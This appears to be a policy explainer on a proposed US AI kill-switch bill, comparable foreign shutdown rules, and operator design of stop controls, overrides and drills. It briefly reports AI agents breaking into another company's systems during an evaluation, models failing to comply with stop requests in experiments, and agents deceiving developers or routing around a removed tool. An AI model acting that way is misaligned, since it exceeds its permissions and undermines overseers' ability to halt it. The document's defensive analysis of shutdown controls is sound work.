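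4. The company also notifies operators and users, as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them.
5. The Secretary verifies compliance, for example through an audit or inspection, and reports to Congress.

A company that thinks the order was a mistake will need the preserved records to prove it. The notice to users is less helpful because the bill doesn't require it to include the reasons for the order. The bill also exempts from freedom-of-information laws the non-public information that companies submit.

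The bill also doesn't guarantee a graduated response. When writing rules about the capabilities companies must have, the Secretary must consider throttling and other partial measures, as well as the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, but doesn't have to adopt those measures. An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't expressly require the Secretary to weigh the harm the shutdown itself would do, which could matter more to the hospital than the incident.

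A company can petition the Secretary within 48 hours of an order, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so a company that uses its full 48 hours may wait until a week after the order for an answer. The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, and the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The hospital would be waiting too, but the bill doesn't let it file its own petition. Whether it could sue under general administrative law is an open question.

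Violating an emergency order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company at the $500 million revenue minimum earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine for violating an emergency order would be roughly 15 times its daily revenue. If a company earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its system, its daily revenue exceeds that fine. The largest developers might worry more about a lawsuit from the Attorney General, which the bill also allows. The bill provides no compensation for anyone if the order turns out to be wrong.

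### Would an escape during a test count?

The bill might not cover the best-known recent incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons. The bill excludes structured testing, and OpenAI said the break-in occurred during an internal evaluation that prompted its models to attempt advanced exploitation. The bill also applies to systems that a company offers to others, but the agents used a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

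The government could argue that the test stopped being red-teaming once the agents reached another company's systems. The bill defines red-teaming, a search for weaknesses by adversarial methods, as structured testing "in a controlled environment". But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running. The unreleased model is a harder problem for the government, because a company must have earned $500 million from the technology. OpenAI might meet that requirement only if "technology" includes its related models as well as the one in the test.

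It makes sense to exclude some test results from incident reporting, because testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour so that developers can fix it. In Biyani and colleagues' experiments with stop requests, models failed to comply hundreds of times. If each failure had been a reportable incident, a developer would have had a reason to test less.

California's SB 53 has a narrower exclusion. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Congress could similarly exclude only behaviour that a test was meant to provoke and that stayed inside the test environment. An attack on an outside company would then count even if it began as an experiment.

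The emergency power also depends on the government learning of an incident in time. A covered company would have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The agents in July finished their attack long before such a deadline would have passed.

### The critics and the sponsors

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* calls the bill a possible "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. The date weakens that criticism and may explain why the bill's definitions fit the incident so poorly.

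Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes more substantial objections in the same article. He doubts that the government could use the law fast enough to stop a cyberattack, and the 15-day reporting period supports that doubt. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. That seems less convincing here, since the leading developers' frameworks don't yet commit them to halting a running model. His worry that American companies would fall behind foreign rivals is hard to assess, because nobody knows how often the government would use the power. Maintaining the switch itself would probably cost a modest amount for a company that already hosts its own model.

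His most serious objection is that a government could abuse the power. He considers a mandatory kill switch for a communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" in the wrong hands, and thinks it conflicts with free speech. Reason mentions a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch that its supporters abandoned, partly because of similar concerns. The bill's provisions for consultation, reporting and court review would do more to restrain an official who makes an honest mistake than one who acts in bad faith and needs the system off for only a few days, such as the week before an election.

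The sponsors made their case at the launch, before Reason's article appeared. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Moran said that AI would and should keep advancing.

The argument about process is strengthened by the government's demonstrated willingness to use other laws. The June order against Anthropic was an unpublished export-control measure, whereas an order under the bill would require a defined incident and would let the company go to court. But the bill doesn't rule out the use of other laws, so a future administration that found its procedure inconvenient could presumably use export controls again.

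Critics also doubt how much a switch at a few large companies can achieve. One told Computer Weekly that the bill "controls providers, not crime", since no US order can reach open or foreign copies of a model. The critic also notes that nobody has defined what happens when a false alarm shuts down a critical system. The bill's review procedure partly addresses this for the company, but not for a hospital that depends on its system.

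### Where the bills stand

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lieu wanted to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, after which someone would have to introduce it again. PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, lists ten cosponsors who joined Moran between 15 September and 5 October, nine of them Democrats.

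John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to install a kill switch but let each company decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to advance the bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. He feared that an open-ended requirement would extend to search engines and medical tools, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the committee as a further delay.

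Paul's worry about medical tools applies less to the House bill, because the bill's thresholds would exclude most of these tools. A hospital's tool could still stop working if it relied on a model that the government ordered its developer to shut down.

Other bills were competing for Congress's time. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported in September that insiders thought only a planned bill from senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance before 2027. The original version of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill on overseeing advanced AI, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors outlined a version that would keep state laws with stronger protections, but a week later she had not published the text.

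The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Lieu will chair the House Democrats' caucus. These changes probably improve the prospects of a bill like his, but any bill would still have to get past a Republican president. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects bipartisan openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

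### What can a wrongly stopped operator do?

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have left the authority to shut down a system with its developer. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under their control. They would also have had to state in advance when they would do so, and to consider that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found that only one other proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, takes into account the harm a shutdown could cause. A hospital that knew the developer's conditions for a shutdown beforehand could at least prepare for one, and object if the developer ignored those conditions.

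Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to a developer, a provider or a user, who must comply unless there is "good cause" not to. The hospital could therefore object to a request before the system stops. That would be valuable if the X-ray system was working properly, but it would also let a careless operator stall in a real emergency. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency anyway, because it is spread across the whole government and nobody has the specific job of using it. The act also lets the minister recommend, but not require, that companies build in an emergency shutdown.

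Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that halts them in a safe state. The provider must build it, and the people the operator assigns to oversee the system may use it. Public authorities may not, but they can order a system off the market. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

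The stop-button requirement and the operator's duty to suspend use are not yet in force. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Under Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the competent agency can require a suspension without waiting for them to fail to do so. China's 2023 rules for generative AI let regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Chinese technical requirements also provide for suspending any user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. A person who repeats a misunderstood question could trigger that rule without meaning any harm.

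The table compares what these rules and proposals offer the operator that receives the order, such as the hospital. General contract and administrative law may offer more.

| Rule or proposal | Who decides to stop | What a wrongly stopped operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Petition or go to court, but only if it is itself a covered company; others receive a notice |
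| AI Emergency Button Act (blocked) | Developer | Ask the developer to reconsider |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer | Argue that the developer's stated conditions weren't met |
| Korea's emergency shutdown | Head of any central agency | Refuse for good cause, if it received the request |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) (postponed) | Operator | Resume when it judges that it is safe |
| China's 2023 rules | Regulators | Correct the violation first, unless the case is serious |

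Operators have the most control when they decide for themselves whether to stop a system, and the least when someone else stops the model it depends on. A hospital using that model would have to rely on the developer to appeal, and their interests may differ. A developer with several models might accept an order against one and move its customers to another, even if the hospital had spent a year testing the original.

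SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act both encourage developers to shut systems down too often. A developer could face penalties for not stopping a system, but neither the AI Kill Switch Act as written nor SB 1047 as Perez describes it would compensate a hospital for a needless shutdown. Making developers pay for every mistaken shutdown would have the opposite effect, since they would hesitate when speed mattered most. A compromise would excuse a developer that acted in good faith on reasonable evidence, but make it pay if it kept a system off after learning that the alarm was false.

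### Who may turn it back on?

Perez found no instrument that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. An operator whose system has been stopped therefore cannot know what it has to prove. Anthropic faced the same problem in June, because no statute set out what it had to do to regain permission.

He proposes that every emergency order identify the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users and state its reasons. It should also set the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that they are met. Affected parties should be able to get a prompt review, and the hospital would be one of them if "affected" has its ordinary meaning. The order should expire after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary.

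Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a shutdown order has no expiry date and an unanswered petition counts as a refusal, so an overworked agency can keep a harmless system off by missing a deadline. If orders expired, an agency that missed a renewal deadline could let a dangerous system come back on. An expiry date still seems preferable for a product that many people depend on, provided that the agency can renew the order quickly and knows well in advance when it will lapse.

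Some proposals let the company that runs a service decide when to restart it. California's PAUSE Act, which didn't become law, would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours. The chatbot could have resumed only after a human moderator had read the exchange in context and decided what to do. The moderator would have been an employee or agent of the company, so a novelist whose dialogue triggered the pause would have had to wait for the company to recognise the mistake.

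The developer of the X-ray system can best explain the repair but profits from declaring it a success. The regulator is more independent but may not have the staff to check the repair. The hospital can do its own test by running the repaired system on old X-rays whose urgency its radiologists already know, before letting it sort new ones.

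## How can a design balance oversight against operator authority?

A firm that runs an AI agent has to decide how its own stop controls work, whatever the law eventually says about who may stop a system. If the agent pays wages and invoices, the firm wants to catch a bad payment quickly, but it also wants the other payments to go out on time. Most design choices help with one of these goals but hinder the other somewhat.

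### Stopping as little as will work

A guide to kill switches from the technology trade publication TechTarget describes less drastic alternatives to a hard stop. A session quarantine suspends one task or queue of transactions, which staff can resume once they have fixed the problem. A circuit breaker acts automatically when a measure such as spending passes a limit, and it can stop only the malfunctioning part of an agent. For example, if a payment agent pays one supplier twice, suspending payments to that supplier is enough, and the others still get paid.

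The European Union's Machinery Regulation already requires combined machines that perform several different operations to allow any unprotected element to be started and stopped separately.

After a narrow halt, the activity may continue elsewhere because, as Perez points out, an agent that loses one tool may try another or take a different route. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers shutdown during tests of agents, warns that stopping an agent could also trigger further activity. Its shutdown controller therefore cancels pending tasks, disables schedules and removes saved instructions that could restart the work. The controller needs a record of which agent started which task. If that record is incomplete, it may have to interrupt unrelated tasks too. Good records therefore protect legitimate users during a halt, as well as helping investigators afterwards.

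If staff understand the fault, they can begin with the narrowest halt, check whether it worked and widen it if necessary. If an intruder may control the agent, it is safer, though more disruptive, to revoke all access and restore it piece by piece, because nobody knows what else the intruder has touched.

A developer and an operator can also agree in advance on how to handle a shutdown. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a contract that sets remedies and notice periods, and that narrows an agent's permissions instead of revoking them if full termination would cause a significant loss. The operator can then plan for a halt. But a notice period would let an agent that is emptying a bank account continue, so the contract would need an exception for emergencies.

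### A short hold, then human review

A pause gives somebody a few minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, gives each agent a pause that staff can lift and a permanent stop. The agent's code checks for both between actions, so a pause doesn't interrupt a payment halfway through. But if the code never reaches the check, the agent won't pause. A firm should therefore also have a way to block payments that doesn't depend on the agent's program.

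*Faramesh* (2026) describes a control layer that can hold a single action until a person approves or rejects it, a time limit expires or new information arrives. If the person approves, the system runs its rules again with the approval as an additional fact, so a rule against paying a blocked supplier can still stop a payment that a manager has approved.

If nobody responds in time, refusing the payment is usually the safer default, since most suppliers can wait until morning. For payments that can't wait, such as wages, the firm needs a second reviewer on call.

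#### An invented comparison

Suppose the payment agent raises 11 alarms in a year, one of them real. A full halt lasts four hours and costs $5,000 an hour in delayed business, for a total of $20,000. A ten-minute hold costs about $833 at the same rate. Reviewers clear all ten false alarms within the ten minutes. They recognise the real alarm 95% of the time and order a full halt. The other 5% of the time, they let the agent continue and the firm loses L dollars.

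- Full halt at every alarm: 11 × $20,000 = $220,000
- Hold at every alarm: 11 × $833.33 ≈ $9,167
- Expected cost of escalating the real alarm: 0.95 × $20,000 = $19,000
- Expected cost of missing it: 0.05 × L

Holding first costs $28,167 + 0.05L in total. This is less than $220,000 as long as L is below $191,833 / 0.05, or about $3.8 million.

The result depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. If they recognise the real alarm only 80% of the time, the limit on L falls to about $970,000. It would fall to about $240,000 at 13.6%, the rate Anthropic's paid testers achieved. The hold also loses much of its advantage if the detector improves. With one false alarm instead of ten, and reviewers who are right 95% of the time, full halts cost $40,000 and the limit on L is about $390,000.

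The calculation assumes that the hold stops all harm while it lasts. If the agent does damage D during those ten minutes, and a full halt would have prevented it, holding first is cheaper only if

D + 0.05L < $191,833

If the hold only alerts reviewers while the agent keeps sending twenty wrong $1,000 payments a minute, D is $200,000. An immediate full halt then costs less, even if the reviewers never make a mistake. A hold should therefore freeze the payments as well as the agent's next decision.

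Perez proposes that the law require a delay before certain actions become final. A bank could hold a transfer before settlement, or a mail system could keep deleted messages recoverable. This would prevent much of D, even for payments the agent sent before the alarm. He would limit the delay to actions that could do enough harm to justify it, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

A false alarm does less harm when it triggers a hold instead of a full halt, so an operator can order a hold on weaker evidence. But more alarms mean more work for reviewers, and a reviewer who approves everything to clear the queue provides no protection. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait and how quickly reviewers decide them. If the workload exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority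 agents or add reviewers. Slowing down or pausing agents delays some legitimate work. Low-risk actions that staff can reverse needn't go to a reviewer.

### Stronger authentication for broader halts

TechTarget describes the manual button on an agent's dashboard as a last resort that typically stops everything, so the simplest control is also the most disruptive. A better design would let many people order a small halt but require stronger proof of identity for a large one. The Machinery Regulation also allows manufacturers to restrict some functions to certain categories of operator.

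The payment firm could use this arrangement:

| Halt | Who can order it | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment | Any employee, or an automatic trigger | One trained reviewer |
| Stop one agent | Anyone on the finance team, with an ordinary login | The team's manager, after checking the agent and its queue |
| Revoke every agent's credentials | Any of four named managers, with a physical security key | Two of the four managers together |

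Stronger authentication delays a broad halt, because a manager may need several minutes to fetch her key. The delay is less harmful because an employee can use a smaller halt to stop the malfunctioning agent in the meantime. If several agents are malfunctioning at once, stopping them individually may take longer than fetching the key.

Perez would have the system check both the identity of the person ordering a halt and her authority to order that particular halt. An employee with a valid login could then stop one agent but not all of them. He makes an exception for agents that control physical equipment, which he says should have a clearly marked manual control for stopping them that anyone present can use without a login.

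### Easy to stop, harder to restart

The table sets stricter rules for lifting a halt than for ordering one because a needless halt delays some payments, while a premature restart may send more money to a thief. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) applies this principle to agents that turn repeated tasks into fixed routines. Anyone in charge, or an automatic check, can withdraw a routine without further authorisation, because that reduces the agent's autonomy. A person must authorise each increase in autonomy, based on a readable account of what will change. The paper calls this reliance on human authorisation a bet that can be lost if operators become complacent.

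Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine must not start unexpectedly when its power or network connection returns, and the interruption must not cancel a stop command already given. Many server programs restart automatically after a crash, which is convenient but can also restart an agent that staff stopped deliberately. The firm should store the stop order somewhere that survives a restart and have the agent's program check for it before doing anything else.

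Machines also need isolators, switches that cut them off from their energy sources. An isolator must be lockable if reconnecting it could endanger people, or if the operator can't check from every accessible point that the energy is still off. A worker inside a machine can lock the isolator so that a colleague can't switch the machine on. The equivalent for an AI agent is a lock on its credentials that only the people investigating an incident can remove.

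According to *Safe AI Evaluation*, restarting an agent requires checking its configuration and reviewing any saved state it will reuse. If an intruder planted an instruction in the agent's memory, restarting without that review would bring it back. After the restart, staff can let the agent prepare a few payments for human approval before it resumes full service.

Requiring a second manager to approve a restart hurts users whose system should never have stopped. If downtime costs a firm $5,000 an hour, a two-hour wait for approval costs it $10,000. The strictest approval rule should therefore apply only to the broadest halt, and one reviewer should be able to lift a brief hold. The firm should also set a deadline for the restart decision, so that a false alarm doesn't keep the system down just because nobody has reviewed it.

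### Emergency overrides

Strict access rules can also lock out the people who need to fix the problem. Microsoft lists ways this can happen in Entra, its cloud service for managing logins. A mobile network may fail, leaving administrators unable to confirm their logins by phone, or the person with the most recent full administrator access may leave the organization. Administrators may also need approval to activate their powers when no colleague with active powers is available to give it. A rule requiring two managers to approve a restart could fail in much the same way.

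An emergency override is access kept in reserve for these situations. Microsoft recommends having at least two emergency accounts that are exempt from rules that would block sign-in. It also recommends giving them a different login method from everyday accounts and storing the credentials in separate fireproof safes. The need for overrides is especially clear in hospitals, where a doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for somebody to repair her login. HIPAA, the US law on health records, requires an emergency access procedure, and Microsoft explains how its emergency accounts fit that requirement.

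An override weakens the original control because it works when other logins don't. Someone who stole the override could restart a hijacked agent after staff had stopped it. Microsoft's advice on how to protect emergency accounts varies. Its main guidance is to use strong multifactor authentication, such as a passkey. But *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends exempting at least one account from multifactor requirements, so that it still works if the authentication service fails. The exemption also makes that account easier to steal.

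Expiry limits how long a thief can use an override, but an expired key is useless in an emergency. Microsoft's rule is that emergency credentials must not expire, while Amazon Web Services' *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* recommends temporary credentials where possible. An operator can reconcile the two by keeping a permanent key in a safe and limiting each use of it to an hour of access. If the emergency lasts longer, the person using the key has to request another hour.

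AWS's *Emergency failover process* keeps an emergency login route closed until the usual AWS login service fails. An administrator then opens the route, which runs through the company's own identity provider (the service that checks employees' logins), and staff ask to join a temporary group. While the route is closed, a thief with a stolen employee login can't use it. The route won't work if the identity provider is also down, so AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* advises preparing for different kinds of failure, including that one.

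Two-person approval involves the same trade-off as requiring several signatures for a chip licence, since it makes both theft and legitimate use harder. In older guidance, Microsoft describes splitting an emergency password into two or three parts and keeping them in separate safes. Suppose each keyholder has a 2% chance of losing their key to a thief in a given year, and is unreachable 5% of the time. If these events are independent, the options compare as follows (invented figures):

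| Rule | Chance that a thief can use the override | Chance that staff can't use it when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 2% | 5% |
| Both of two keyholders | 0.04% | 9.75% |
| Any two of four keyholders | 0.23% | 0.05% |

Requiring any two of four keyholders is better on both measures than relying on a single keyholder, but the advantage is smaller if one event, such as a network failure, can make all four unreachable.

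Logging can reveal misuse quickly and discourage insiders, though it doesn't prevent misuse. Microsoft recommends alerting other administrators whenever anyone signs in to an emergency account. Afterwards, a review should establish whether the use was a drill, an emergency or misuse, and whether the person did only what was authorised. The firm should keep a copy of the log where the emergency account can't change it.

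The firm can also limit what the override does. A finance manager who has lost her usual access needs to cancel queued payments and read the logs, but she doesn't need to restart the agent. An override limited to those two tasks would be much less useful to a thief.

These measures work only for controls the operator owns. If a developer suspends a hospital's account, the hospital's emergency accounts can't restore the model. The developer could offer verified hospitals another 24 hours of service for one named use, such as sorting X-rays, while somebody reviews the suspension. If the suspension was a mistake, patients would avoid a delay. The extra day could also help an intruder who had taken over the hospital's account, so the hospital should have to activate it with a separate credential that it keeps offline.

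### Working without the system

An operator that can manage without its AI system can stop it sooner. Reverting to an earlier version is often the least disruptive fallback, because the rest of the software stays the same. According to Perez, Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires a description of each system's rollback plan, including how long a rollback takes to reach every place the system runs. An operator should ask its developer for that figure, because a fallback that takes a day is little help to a hospital with patients waiting.

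Reverting to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault, so it won't help if both versions mishandle the same invoices. Suspending an account may also block both versions, and the older one may have security weaknesses that the newer one fixed.

Manual work doesn't depend on the developer, but it is slower. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as enough capacity to triage patients or authorise payments. Rules for each sector would set the minimum. He finds that US business continuity rules require recovery plans, but not the ability to provide the service without AI.

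Suppose the payment agent handles 400 payments a day and staff can make 60 by hand. If only 40 are urgent, the firm can cover those for as long as the agent is off, though the other payments will pile up. But staff need to know which 40 are urgent, and the list may be in the system they have just stopped. Perez recommends keeping copies of essential records where the agent can't access them and testing whether staff can restore them. The firm also has to pay to train staff in manual work they rarely do, and that training is easy to cut from the budget while the agent is working.

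A restricted mode may avoid both manual work and a full stop. TechTarget suggests that an agent switch to a blocked or limited mode if it loses contact with the kill switch, since staff can no longer stop it remotely. The payment agent could keep preparing payments without sending them. A network fault would still delay payments to suppliers, but someone could approve the prepared payments as soon as the connection returned.

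### Drills

Microsoft advises testing emergency accounts at least every 90 days and after staff changes. Its *Plan and implement* guide warns that an organisation may otherwise discover during a crisis that its credentials have expired. A drill should also check that signing in triggers an alert, and security staff should know beforehand so they don't treat it as an attack. AWS also recommends practising incident response regularly through "game days".

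TechTarget recommends running shutdown drills on agents in production, with different kinds of failure, to measure response times and confirm that credentials no longer work. *Safe AI Evaluation* adds a check for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. A drill on a live system can interrupt service to customers, so a firm might start with a copy of the agent and simulated payments. It should still test the real controls occasionally, because the copy may have different permissions.

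Reviewers need testing too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends inserting artificial failures into the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. This can also help them stay alert. Even if reviewers catch 20 bad payments out of 20, their true detection rate could be as low as about 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would have to catch 59 out of 59 to support the 95% detection rate in the invented comparison. At one test every three months, that would take almost 15 years, so a firm should insert small tests into everyday work rather than rely on quarterly drills.

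### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what an operator needs to know:

| Measure | What to record | A misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Time from the first sign of harm until the last harmful action stops | Time until the agent's program ends, if its payments remain in the bank's queue |
| Wrongful halts | Legitimate tasks stopped, as a share of all legitimate tasks and of all halts, with the cost to users | Successful appeals alone, since many users never appeal |
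| Time to restore access | Time from the halt until legitimate users can work normally again | Time until somebody approves the restart |
| Success in drills | Share of drills in which everything stopped, the override worked and service returned, each within its target time | Share of drills in which somebody pressed the button |

The slowest halts matter as much as the average. If nine halts take one minute each and a tenth takes two hours because nobody was awake, the median is still one minute. Firms should also record holds separately from full halts, or a design that replaces one long halt with five short holds will look worse.

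An operator should look at the four measures together because improving one can worsen another. Raising the alarm threshold reduces wrongful halts but may lengthen the time to halt, and restarting without a review restores access sooner but may bring the fault back. If developers published these figures for their own halts, a hospital choosing between two models could compare how quickly each developer stops a dangerous system and how long a wrongly suspended customer waits to regain access.
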